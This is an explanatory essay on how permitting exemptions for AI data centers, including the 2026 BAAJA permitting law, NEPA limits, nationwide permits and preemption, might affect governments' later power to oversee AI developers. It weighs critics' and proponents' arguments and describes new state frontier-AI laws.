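# Regulatory exemptions for AI data centers and governments' later power over AI development

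## What is being exempted, and what control a government could lose

AI data centers are large buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence models and run them for customers. Since 2025, several governments have tried to get more of them built faster by exempting them from rules. An exemption, or carve-out, removes or shortens a requirement for a class of projects while others must still meet it in full, or moves the decision to an authority more likely to approve them. For example, it might excuse a project from an environmental study or prevent a town from rejecting it. The largest step so far in the United States is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), a permitting law that President Donald Trump signed on December 3, 2026.

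Most of the public dispute over these exemptions is about the pollution, land use and electricity bills that come with the buildings and their power supply. Another worry is about AI development itself. A government may later want to make AI developers do things they would rather not do, such as hand over a model for testing or delay a training run. It might have less power to insist if it had already waived its requirements to get the data centers built, but that depends largely on what the requirements were and whether they ever gave anyone power over AI.

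### What a data center needs from government

A large data center is more like a factory than an office block. The Congressional Research Service, in *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), describes a proposal in Pennsylvania, Project Bolt, that could put 18 buildings on 700 acres and cost $15 billion. American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, about 4.4% of the country's consumption, and a Department of Energy study projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours by 2028. Projects of this size are subject to government control at several points, and in the United States different levels of government are in charge at each.

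Most American data centers stand on private land, where a town or county usually decides through its zoning rules whether one can be built and on what conditions. The state sets the framework for these decisions. No federal agency licenses data centers as such, and the Congressional Research Service notes that no single federal process applies to all of them. Local refusal has become a serious obstacle. According to polling in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026), 71% of Americans would now oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, and some places have temporarily halted their approval or construction.

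Data centers may also need air pollution permits under the Clean Air Act. They keep diesel generators for emergencies, and some have gas turbines on site for everyday power, both of which pollute. The developers of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, for example, announced 360 megawatts of gas turbines. The Act is federal, but state agencies issue most of the permits under authority that the federal government has delegated to them.

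Water permitting is partly similar. States issue most permits to discharge into rivers, but a developer who wants to fill in a wetland or stream generally needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, a federal agency. The state can first certify whether the project will meet its water quality standards.

A developer can buy electricity from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant, or generate power on site. State commissions supervise most utilities, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission. On-site generation can also involve FERC if it requires an interstate gas pipeline, or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if it uses a reactor. A developer's choice of power source therefore partly determines its regulators. The Congressional Research Service reports that some developers have said on-site power would be faster because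 it avoids certain steps that utility-owned plants must go through.

Nobody can build on federal land without authorization from the agency that manages it. Because that agency is a landlord as well as a regulator, it can write terms into a lease that it would have no authority to impose on a private landowner.

### How an environmental review works

Much of the American effort to speed up construction concerns the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it.

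NEPA applies only when a federal agency acts, for instance by issuing a permit, leasing land or paying for part of a project. The agency first decides whether its decision is a "major federal action". If it is, the agency checks whether the decision belongs to a class that it or Congress has already declared harmless enough to go without detailed study. If not, the agency usually writes a fairly short environmental assessment to find out whether the effects would be significant. If it expects significant effects, it writes a longer environmental impact statement. For this statement, the agency announces that it is starting, publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives, takes public comments and answers them in a final version before it decides.

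After completing a NEPA review, an agency can still approve a harmful project. NEPA only requires it to study the project's environmental effects and publish its findings. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from the sponsors of BAAJA, describes the result of the review as an "informational document" and states that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome". To refuse a project, an agency has to rely on another law, such as the Clean Water Act.

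Developers feared NEPA because of the lawsuits it allowed. An opponent could argue in court that the environmental study was inadequate, and a judge who agreed could cancel the approval until the agency improved the study. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports two estimates of the delay. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that among solar and wind projects that had gone through full impact statements, those challenged in court took 53 months to reach operation, against 38 months for the rest. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, reviewed 387 appeals court cases decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the challenges to energy projects, but the litigation delayed those projects by 3.9 years on average. Neither figure cleanly isolates the effect of being sued, since opponents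 presumably challenge the more contentious projects, which might have been slow anyway. Still, developers had reason to fear even a suit they expected to win, and that gave opponents bargaining power.

Many data centers never need a NEPA review. A center on private land that buys its power from the grid and disturbs no wetland may involve no federal decision to review. A permit that a state issues under delegated authority is not a federal action, and Congress exempted Clean Air Act decisions from NEPA in 1974. The review matters mainly for centers on federal land and for some of the pipelines, transmission lines and reactors that supply other centers.

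Even there, the review's subject is the environment, and the Supreme Court has read that subject narrowly. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court held that a review of a railway for carrying oil did not have to cover the drilling and refining at either end of the line. The environmental lawyer David Bookbinder writes in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that the justices also told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies on what a review should cover. Courts are therefore very unlikely to require a data center's review to cover its AI models.

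### The kinds of exemption

A *categorical exclusion* is a class of actions that an agency or Congress has exempted from detailed environmental review, on the ground that such actions normally have no significant effect. An excluded project still needs any permits that other laws require. Congress can also provide that some kind of decision is not a major federal action, so that NEPA doesn't apply at all. BAAJA does this for 15 kinds of action, including some gas pipeline work, by the count in More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. The group campaigns for public lands and opposed the bill, but its account gives page references to the Congressional Record. The bill as introduced also let an agency combine several existing exclusions to cover one project, or accept a state or tribal review in place of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American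 Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026).

*FAST-41* is Title 41 of the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act of 2015. It gives large qualifying projects a coordinated timetable for their federal reviews and permits, but it waives no permits. A federal council posts the timetable on a public website, and an agency that wants to change a date must justify the change. Opponents of these projects have also had two years to sue instead of the usual six. BAAJA shortens that period further for approvals announced after its enactment, according to Democrats on the Senate's energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees.

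Under the Clean Water Act, the Army Corps of Engineers can issue a *nationwide permit*, a single general permit for a whole category of work in wetlands and streams. A developer needs no individual permit if the project fits the category and the developer accepts the standard conditions. There are currently 60 general permits, for activities ranging from mooring buoys to cranberry production (Bookbinder 2026, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*). The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) doubles their term from five years to ten. The Corps therefore has to reconsider the conditions half as often, which matters more for a fast-changing industry like AI data centers than for cranberry production.

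*Special zones* are bounded areas where a state applies different rules, taxes or administration to attract investment. Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, offer developers help with planning approval and grid connections. The nearest American equivalent is a program that offers developers federal sites.

*Preemption* means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or applying its own rules. The requirement may stay the same while someone else gains the power to decide. For example, states normally decide where power lines go, but FERC has "backstop" authority to approve certain interstate lines when a state refuses or fails to act. Congress had limited that authority to designated corridors, and BAAJA extends it beyond them, as the law firm Orrick explains in *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development* (2026). A higher level of government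 can also leave a lower one's power in place but make it harder to use. Under BAAJA, states can still refuse a water quality certificate, but they must now justify the refusal by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. Bookbinder points out that they face no such burden when they grant one.

### From the AI Action Plan to BAAJA

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, with building data centers quickly as a main aim. The administration proposed new categorical exclusions for data centers, wider use of FAST-41, a possible nationwide permit and the use of federal land.

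Trump signed Executive Order 14318 the same day, turning much of this into instructions to agencies. The order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, along with the power plants, lines and pipelines that serve them. It tells agencies to identify categorical exclusions that could apply, to find suitable federal sites, and to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not make the project subject to NEPA. It also revoked Executive Order 14141, which President Joe Biden had issued six months earlier to offer federal sites to developers who accepted certain obligations. As that revocation shows, a new president can undo an executive order more easily than a statute.

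Four senators, two from each party, introduced BAAJA on September 30, 2026. To move it quickly, the Senate put the permitting text into H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill that the House had already passed. The Senate passed the result by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, and the House agreed by 249 to 176 on December 1, according to the legislative record in LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025). The House made no changes, so the text the Senate passed in November is the law. Many summaries describe the September bill, which the sponsors revised before the Senate vote.

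Under the new law, anyone who wants to challenge an environmental review has 150 days to sue, down from as long as six years. Joule Post treats this as the most drastic change. Bookbinder, who opposed the bill from the start, is less troubled by it, reasoning that people who have followed a review can decide within 150 days and generally sue as fast as they can anyway. The conditions on who may sue are arguably more restrictive. A challenger must have raised the issue during the public comment period and must allege direct harm. In November the sponsors clarified that the comment condition would not apply to projects whose comment period was already over.

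The sponsors also changed which courts hear NEPA cases. The September bill sent them to the federal appeals court for the project's region. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, the sponsors then added exceptions, including for projects under the Natural Gas Act and the Federal Power Act, whose cases go to the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Those two acts govern interstate gas pipelines and much of electricity transmission, so a fair share of the disputes about powering data centers will presumably go to that court.

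The change of remedy is more significant, because a judge who finds a review inadequate can no longer cancel the approval. The judge sends the review back to the agency, and the approval stays in effect while the agency corrects the review. A judge also cannot stop construction in the meantime solely because of a possible NEPA violation. Bookbinder probably overstates the change in calling it an effective repeal of NEPA, on the grounds that an agency that skimps on a review no longer puts the project at risk. Bookbinder conceded in an October memo that judges had already become reluctant to cancel approvals, knowing that the agency would usually reach the same decision again. But a developer could still have drawn a judge willing to cancel the approval, and the change removes that risk.

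Agencies must complete a full impact statement within two years and a shorter assessment within one, limits that Congress first put into NEPA in 2023. They must also rewrite their NEPA procedures by June 1, 2027, 180 days after the signing, the same interval as in the September bill. Under that bill, the head of an agency that missed a deadline could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency had finished the work. The sponsors kept a similar travel ban in November.

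People disagree about how much time these changes will save. In a letter to the House, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a group of law professors pointed out that the median impact statement took 2.2 years in 2024, already 28% less than in 2020. The White House cites an average of 4.5 years for permitting an energy project. Both figures could be right, because the first is a median for all impact statements and the second is an average for energy projects.

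BAAJA is a general permitting law that covers wind farms and mines as much as AI projects, but the law professors named AI data centers and the fossil fuel industries as its principal beneficiaries. Heatmap's reporters thought it would help data centers only in some respects. It does contain burdens for them, including a requirement that FERC set rules to protect other customers from the costs of connecting very large computing loads. Both views concerned buildings and electricity. Another part of the law, on "project certainty", limits a federal agency's power to revoke or alter approvals it has already given.

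### Information, permission and enforcement

A government's *oversight capacity* is its ability to know what AI developers do, to require or refuse things, and to enforce its decisions. A government can have any one of these abilities without the others, and data centers offer an example of each.

One thing a government could lose is information about data centers. The Clean Cloud Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency collect electricity data from data centers and their suppliers. The BAAJA text that its sponsors circulated in November also has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities". Officials could use such figures to estimate roughly how much computing a site can do, but not to learn what anyone had trained there.

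The turbines at Abilene are an example of control through permission. They cannot lawfully run without an air permit, which a state regulator can refuse or grant on condition that the owner installs better pollution controls. But a regulator may refuse a permit only for reasons its statute recognises. If it refused one because of what an AI model might do, it would very probably lose in court.

In 2025, Texas adopted a law relevant to enforcement. It requires large data centers to accept being disconnected before other customers when electricity runs short. Few regulators anywhere have such direct control over computers. But the legislature meant the law for grid emergencies and did not authorise anyone to use it against a company that breaks a rule about AI.

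None of these examples gives a government authority over AI development itself. If building permits matter to AI policy, they matter mostly as *leverage*, a government's ability to get a firm to do things by credibly threatening to withhold or take away something the firm needs. A firm that badly wants a site or a grid connection may agree to conditions that no regulator could have imposed directly.

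The exemptions affect these abilities in quite different ways. An agency that applies a categorical exclusion gives up information but keeps whatever power it had to refuse. With a nationwide permit, the agency gives up in advance its power to refuse anyone who fits the category, until the permit expires. FAST-41 gives an agency less time, which removes some of the pressure it could exert by being slow. BAAJA's limits on lawsuits hardly affect an agency's own powers, but they weaken the neighbours, tribes and environmental groups who used to enforce NEPA through the courts. Preemption may only move power from one government to another, leaving the total unchanged. It is therefore a mistake to add up all these exemptions as "deregulation" and infer that "the state" has grown weaker by that amount.

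Whether exemptions leave governments with less power over AI is therefore several questions. The government that loses power might be the one that granted the exemption, a later administration that inherits it, or a state or town that the exemption bypassed. It might lose control over a data center's pollution and electricity, over *compute* (the chips and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models), or over what developers do with that compute. Evidence is plentiful on control over pollution and electricity but scarce on control over what developers do with compute, which makes it tempting to draw conclusions about the second from the first.

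Whether a government loses anything by granting an exemption also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a company wants to build on private land, with power from the grid and no wetlands in the way, a federal exemption from environmental review takes nothing from the federal government, because there was no review to give up. If the same company wants a federal site, the government holds something of value and may lose by handing it over quickly. It might otherwise have put the project through the ordinary procedure and approved it three years later on much the same terms, or it might have asked for commitments about AI in return for the speed. The company might also have gone abroad, which the Congressional Research Service says could happen if American power supplies fall short. The government would then have had no lease with the company and no jurisdiction over the building.

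## The case that exemptions weaken later control

The argument that exemptions cost governments future power over AI has five steps:

1. A developer needs a government's consent at only a few moments, and the approval of a building is one of them.
2. Officials who review a project get information they would not otherwise have.
3. Agencies that stop reviewing projects lose the staff and skill to do it.
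4. Officials find it hard to undo an approval once they have given it.
5. An industry that has built its facilities has the money and the motive to fight new rules.

If all five points are true, a government that exempts a project gives up power and knowledge, and then loses the means of getting them back. Campaigners and lawyers have made most of these points, but usually separately and about the buildings and their electricity supply.

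### The critics and their reasons

The most detailed proposals are in the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), by Kate Brennan and Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. The toolkit is meant to help towns, states and Congress stop, slow or restrict data center construction. Most of the institute's reasons concern water, pollution, electricity bills and lost tax revenue. The toolkit cites an estimate that Texas alone lost more than $1 billion in revenue to data centers in 2025. The institute also objects to what companies do with AI, particularly surveillance, and hopes that local campaigns will together "redirect the industry's trajectory".

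Environmental groups make a narrower case. In October 2026, 185 organisations wrote to congressional leaders to oppose BAAJA. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (2026), they objected to the 150-day limit on lawsuits, the deadlines for reviews and the weaker state and tribal authority over water. They also objected to a new right for developers of gas pipelines and power plants to sue for public money when an agency denied or delayed a permit. This right would make it expensive for agencies to refuse permits even when they could lawfully do so. Jenna Ruddock of Free Press Action, one of the groups, said communities wanted "more public oversight and community control, not less".

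Amanda Garcia, a lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), similarly asked for accountability so that data centers would not bring "dirtier air, less water, more noise, and higher bills". These arguments concern pollution, money and local democracy, and do not depend on any view about AI models.

Environmentalists were divided over BAAJA. According to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026), several clean energy groups supported it because they expected it to help them build. Earthjustice, an environmental law organisation, campaigned against the bill but praised its provisions on the electricity grid.

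### Consent

In many American towns, a data center that fits the zoning rules gets approval automatically. The AI Now Institute objects that this "by-right" approval prevents a town from attaching conditions, and recommends a conditional use permit instead. The developer then has to apply to the zoning board, which can require a water plan or noise controls, and the town can revoke the permit later if the owner stops complying.

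Some towns have used their power to refuse data centers. Groton, Connecticut, paused approvals of those above a certain size for a year, then banned any larger than 12,500 square feet. Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project without knowing which company was behind it, and the developer withdrew. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted 20 projects worth $98 billion that local resistance blocked or delayed between April and June 2025, according to Lawfare. Some of the delayed projects may have gone ahead since. Still, a firm racing its competitors might make large concessions to avoid a delay.

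Some states have responded by limiting towns' authority through reduced permit requirements, faster decision deadlines and narrower grounds for refusal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). These measures fit the argument better than a NEPA exemption does, because NEPA review never gave agencies the power to refuse.

The power to refuse a project also gives a government little leverage if the developer can easily go elsewhere. The AI Now Institute describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected many of the same people. In Tucson, Arizona, the developer of a data center for Amazon continued with the project after the city council rejected it. An approval gives a government much leverage only if the developer needs that particular site or connection, or if enough other places are also refusing.

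### Information

A government that requires developers to apply for approval can also require them to disclose information about their projects. The AI Now Institute wants developers to disclose their projected water and energy use, their emissions, their tax breaks and the names of all the companies involved, including shell companies and financiers. Many developers prefer secrecy. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had a nondisclosure agreement, which bars officials from telling the public about the deal. Pima County, Arizona, now makes these agreements expire 90 days before it votes on a project.

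Alys Campaigne, who leads the Southern Environmental Law Center's climate work, raised the same concern about the federal AI Action Plan, saying that people across the South wanted "more information about the infrastructure demands for AI, not less". The New Lede's *Trump AI plan would “ramp up exploitation” of people and the environment* (2025) reports her remark and adds that a NEPA exclusion would make information harder for affected communities to get. Inside Climate News' *Trump’s AI Action Plan Waives Federal Environmental Rules* reports that the proposed nationwide water permit also worried environmentalists, because developers could build without first telling the public how they would affect local water. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy warns that when officials choose sites quickly, residents may learn how much water a project will take only after it has its permits.

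The claim depends on reviews being the only practical way to get this information, and they may not be. The AI Now Institute says nobody comprehensively tracks the resources data centers use. It proposes requiring a full environmental impact statement for every data center and creating a public federal database to which every operator would report its water and energy use each month. If Congress created the database, it could exempt data centers from review and still know more about them than it does now.

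A review can reveal even less about AI. The institute's list of subjects for an impact statement covers water, electricity, emissions and noise, but not the number of chips or their purpose. Some developers apply before they have a tenant, so they may not know who will use the building. Even after it opens, a cloud company may rent its computers to thousands of customers. At most, a government could learn from a review that a large site was planned and who was paying for it, which would help an AI regulator decide where to look.

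### Staff and skill

Exemptions could also leave agencies less able to do reviews, a risk that critics have discussed much less. Agencies employ hydrologists, engineers and lawyers to assess applications. If most applications become exempt, legislators have less reason to fund those jobs. When the staff leave, the agency loses their knowledge of which developers understate their water use and which promises tend to get broken. Even if a later government quickly restored the review requirement, it might need years to find people who could apply it.

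The AI Now Institute comes close to making this point when it recommends that independent experts review each major stage of an approval. A town without its own experts has to rely on the developer's figures.

Supporting the claim would require evidence that agencies shrink when they have fewer reviews to do, since they might instead move their staff to harder cases. The effect also depends on the kind of exemption, and BAAJA contains both categorical exclusions and deadlines. An exclusion removes work, whereas a deadline leaves the same work to be done faster and could even be a reason to hire.

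The skills would also have to be useful for overseeing AI. A wetlands specialist cannot test a model for dangerous abilities. An engineer who studies large electricity users has somewhat more relevant skills, and might notice an unreported computing site or recognise an implausible account of what a site was doing. But AI oversight would mostly need kinds of specialists that environmental agencies have never employed.

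### Undoing an approval

Earthjustice's lawyers put most weight on permanence, writing in *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) that the bill would "freeze federal analysis in time and cast permits in stone". They objected that it would make a wide range of federal decisions irreversible and change several statutes so that agencies could not consider new information, including new science. The bill's exceptions also did not cover a later administration that concluded its predecessor had broken the law in issuing a permit.

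The lawyers thought the drafters probably wanted to protect projects such as wind farms from hostile administrations. But the provisions covered any project with a "non-Federal sponsor", including a data center on public land. The guide dates from October, before the sponsors revised the bill, so some details may differ from the final law. The project certainty limits remained in the version Congress passed, as ABC News reported in December.

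Earthjustice warned of "damage that a future president will be unable to repair" in its November campaign page *This bill will fast-track the dirty data center buildout* (2026), referring to harm to land, water and wildlife. A similar argument about AI would be that officials will know far more about the technology in 2030 than they did when they approved the data centers, and may want different terms.

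The AI Now Institute worries about weak enforcement as well as permanent approvals. In Benton County, Arkansas, breaking the data center ordinance carries a $1,000 fine, which is unlikely to deter a company spending billions. The institute wants towns to be able to revoke a permit or withdraw a building's occupancy certificate, though it advises them to check whether withdrawal would be legal.

Exemptions weaken later control only if the law bars governments from changing the terms of a data center's approval, or if changing them would be so burdensome that officials will not try. Changing those terms would also have to help the government control AI development. A government that wants to inspect a model can pass a law about models without reopening a wetlands permit. The permit matters only if the government needs a threat or has no other power over the company.

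### An industry that defends itself

AI companies already have political power, and critics expect data center construction to give them more. In comments to the federal government, EPIC (2024), a privacy group, argued that a handful of corporations were racing to dominate AI and cloud computing to "cement their power into the future". It described utilities and fossil fuel producers as willing accomplices. If that is right, a later government that wanted to restrict data centers would face opposition from the companies that sell them energy as well as the ones that run them.

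The industry has asked for exemptions. In March 2025 the Data Center Coalition, a lobbying group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, recommended an overhaul of NEPA, faster water permits and access to federal land. It also wanted the time limit for suing over energy permits cut from six years to five months, Inside Climate News reported. BAAJA's limit is 150 days, or about five months. *Permitting the AI Bubble* (Johnson, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the bill, matches three other demands from a coalition that wanted more data centers to particular titles of BAAJA.

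The industry got much of what it wanted, but these matches don't show that its lobbying was decisive. Energy companies of all kinds had wanted faster permits for years. BAAJA also makes data centers pay for their own grid connections, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who supported it, called it a "whack against an industry run amok".

It is also unclear how much the exemptions themselves add to the industry's influence. Amazon and Google were rich before their data centers received any exemptions. The claim holds only if the exemptions lead to substantially more building than would have happened anyway, and if that building gains the companies more political strength than it loses them. It clearly loses them some, since Heatmap found that fights over data centers had broken out in hundreds of towns and dominated the 2026 midterm elections.

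### From data centers to AI development

The claim about lobbying is the easiest to apply to AI, because the companies that want permits also care about AI rules. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes technology leaders putting tens of millions of dollars into super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections, to shape AI policy. Groups led by technology employees who want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets. Exemptions could therefore weaken AI regulation if they make the companies richer, even when the building permits have nothing to do with AI rules.

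The other claims also assume that a government can use its control over a building to influence what happens inside. The critics mostly rely on separate laws for that. The AI Now Institute's conditions for a local permit cover water, energy, noise and jobs, but not how a company trains or tests its models. Its federal proposals state that "AI regulation goes hand in hand with data center regulation", meaning that governments should adopt both, not that one can replace the other. It does endorse a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would link the two more directly by halting construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation.

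Brookings comes closest to making the argument about AI itself. It treats land-use disputes as a proxy for public anxiety about what AI will do to jobs and daily life, and reports warnings from lawmakers of both parties that a few companies hold too much power. These concerns may explain why people fight data centers, but a town that wins such a fight doesn't necessarily gain any control over AI, since the company can train the same model somewhere else.

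Suppose that in 2029 the federal government wants developers to submit their most capable models for testing before they train the next ones. Congress could require this by law, whatever exemptions it granted in 2026. The exemptions would matter if Congress could not agree on a law and the president had to bargain. A company that urgently wanted a federal site might agree to testing, but only if the government still had the site to offer and could credibly withhold it. The exemptions might also matter if Congress passed a law and a company resisted it, because officials would then want information about the company's facilities and a way to pressure the company.

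### What the argument depends on

The argument depends largely on whether any government would have asked for commitments about AI in exchange for a site or permit. A defender can reply that even if the officials who granted an exemption would not have asked, the power to do so was worth keeping for a later administration with different aims. The value of that power depends on how likely such an administration is and whether the law would let it set such conditions.

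A government's later power also depends on how often developers need its approval. A company that needs more computing power every year will also need more land and electricity, so a government that set no conditions in 2026 could set some in 2028, unless the exemption still applied. But if most of the important building happens in the next few years, the government may not get a comparable chance later.

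A company cannot move a data center once it is built. This could expose the company to new demands from the state, or it could make the state dependent on the company for tax revenue and computing power and unwilling to risk a confrontation. The argument that exemptions weaken later control assumes that the state's dependence will usually outweigh the company's exposure.

Finally, a town that can no longer refuse a data center has lost a real power, but it was never likely to inspect AI models. Its loss weakens control over AI development only if its refusal would have helped someone else exercise that control, perhaps by slowing construction while Congress wrote a law or by making companies more willing to accept one.

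## The case that little control is lost and some is gained

A government that speeds up data center construction may end up with more power over AI than one that slows it down. Some advocates of faster permits argue that governments can inspect, tax and direct only the data centers on their own territory, so they should want them built there. Another argument is that environmental permits never gave officials any say over AI models, and that governments have been gaining that say through other laws. A third is that elaborate procedure weakens governments, so cutting it makes them better able to act. The three arguments are independent, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

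### Keeping data centers within reach

In *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned that without faster approvals the largest computing projects might move offshore, "undermining America's leverage over compute governance". Compute governance means using control over chips and data centers to influence AI, so the think tank was concerned about AI development as well as construction.

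An American official with a court order can enter a data center in Texas and read its records. In Abu Dhabi, the official would need help from the Emirati government, which might have reasons to refuse. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, adds that a company with capital sunk in a country is easier to "regulate, inspect, and negotiate with" than one that serves it from another continent. The paper compares computing power to oil. A country with even a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real harm to others if it could credibly take that share offline, and the United States had about three-quarters of the most advanced computing power in 2025. If the paper is right, a government whose environmental review drives a data center abroad loses far more control than the review gave it.

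The AI developer Anthropic argued for faster permits in *Build AI in America* (2025). It expected a single training run in 2028 to need a data center with 5 gigawatts of power, and the leading American companies to need a total of 20 to 25 gigawatts for training alone. Construction could take up to two years, so developers would need their approvals by 2026, and many approvals take too long to meet that deadline. Anthropic considered state and local zoning especially onerous. It proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy lease land to developers, who would face a NEPA review instead of a zoning board. The federal government could shorten the review by studying data centers in general before anyone chose a site, by adopting more categorical exclusions, or by asking Congress for a narrow exemption.

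Anthropic raised the possibility that America would "offshore the requisite infrastructure" but did not estimate how much would move abroad. It argued for faster permits on the grounds of national security, jobs and technological leadership. It did not argue that they would help officials control companies like Anthropic, though its plan might have had that effect, because a developer on federal land is the government's tenant.

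Nobody appears to have counted the data centers that left the United States because of slow permits. The best substitute is a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who estimated the costs, taxes, opening date and revenue over twelve years for a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. In the United States, a year's delay lowered the project's value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. The data center could earn nearly $200 million a month, but the loss is much less than a year's revenue because a delay mostly postpones that revenue. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates. With a year added only to the American timeline, the United States fell to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

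The model is decent evidence that developers care about time, but much weaker evidence that they would leave. The Emirates' advantage over the United States was only 3.5%, and a 5% rise in revenue would increase a project's value by more than twice that. A company with good commercial reasons to stay might accept a slightly lower return. There is also little capacity elsewhere to move to yet. All the major AI data centers that companies have publicly reported in Europe seem to have less combined computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

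The researchers also left out the early stage of getting land and planning permission, because they could not compare it reliably across countries. Many exemptions are meant to shorten that stage. The biggest problem they found for most developers was connecting to the grid. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and an exemption from environmental review does not shorten that wait.

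Exemptions therefore probably differ in how much computing they keep in the country. NEPA rarely applies to data centers on private land, so waiving it there can't keep many in the country. Overriding a town's ban or speeding up a transmission line might keep more. But a developer that one town refuses can usually try another American town before looking abroad, and the project that met opposition in Memphis moved only across the state line.

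A company that builds data centers abroad is still subject to American law. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a host country does not automatically control the models trained there, and that the home countries of the leading developers have "the first claim on setting the rules". Congress could require a Californian company to test its models no matter where it trained them, although officials would find it harder to check compliance for models trained abroad.

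A government can regulate AI developers even when it hosts few of their computers. The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing. Yet since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). These powers work because developers want European customers.

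Market access gives a government much less power over a model that a company trains abroad and uses only internally. To find out about such a model, officials might need to enter the data center or see its records, in which case the country it was in would matter a great deal.

### Environmental permits were never about AI

The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* shows how little a government could learn or do about AI through an environmental review. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency that authorises railways, had approved an 88-mile line in Utah's Uinta Basin. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the Board's review was too narrow.

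In May 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8-0. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), a legal publisher's summary, the justices faulted the appeals court for not giving the Board the "substantial deference" that NEPA requires and for expecting it to study projects "separate in time and place" from the railway. In the majority opinion, Justice Brett Kavanaugh called NEPA a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

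Lawyers disagree about how new the ruling was. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, emphasises continuity with earlier cases, including a 1976 decision that already required courts to defer to agencies about which effects to study.

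A review of a data center can cover its electricity use, water use and diesel fumes, because these are effects of the project itself. The use of an AI model a year after its training is at least as remote from the building as a refinery is from a railway, and it usually isn't an environmental effect at all. Courts now defer to agencies about what a review contains, so they might well allow an agency to add a few pages on the risks of AI. But NEPA only requires agencies to study effects, so a government that waives the review loses no authority to judge AI models.

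### What the new AI laws let governments demand

Governments have passed laws aimed at AI developers during the building boom. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, two months after the Trump administration published its plan to speed up data center construction. The law covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

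These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Environmental permits don't provide governments with information like this, and developers must report it whether they train their models in new or old data centers.

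New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires the same risk plans and transparency reports as SB 53, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York shortens the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the state has also given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The office may therefore be able to add requirements as the technology changes, without waiting for the legislature.

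Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own risk plans, and must give the state a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that no other state requires this. From January 2027, large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

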